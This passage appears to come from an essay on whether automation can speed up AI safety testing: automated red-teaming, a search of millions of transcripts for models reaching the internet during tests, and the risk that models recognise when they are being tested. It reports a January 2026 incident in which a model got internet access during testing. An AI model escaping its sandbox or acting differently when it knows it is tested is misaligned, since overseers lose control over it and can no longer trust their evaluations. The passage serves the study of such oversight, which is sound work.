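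Supporters of automated testing hope to speed up the research instead. Anthropic aims to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards, probably using a lot of automation, that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug-bounty programme combined. If 500 automated attackers were each as good as a human tester, they could complete 4,720 hours of attacks, which once took hundreds of people, in under ten hours.

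Automation already allows checks too large for people to do by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that the company's models had reached the internet during tests. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reviewing one per minute would have needed more than 80 working years.

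An earlier, quicker search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, including a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic found that group in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. The larger search then found nothing else as serious, but it looked for one kind of fault that people already knew how to recognise. An automated search for an unknown kind of fault is much harder to design, and it is hard to tell how much such a search has missed.

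Automation therefore seems likely to shorten most tests of finished models, because their length depends on the number of runs, attacks or transcripts. It could also help with unsolved research by running more computer experiments. It does little to speed up a laboratory trial, and it may not help when models can tell they are being tested, if they recognise automated tests even more easily than human ones. For the dangers in these last two cases, the argument for slower development is stronger than the argument against it, unless developers can take an easy precaution instead of waiting for the answer.

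Researchers could test part of this disagreement by predicting the result of the next laboratory trial from automated tests alone and publishing the prediction before the trial ends. If such predictions proved right for several trials and several generations of models, companies would have a good reason to trust the quick tests for the next model. If the predictions failed, a company that relied on the quick tests to launch sooner would have no sound basis for doing so.
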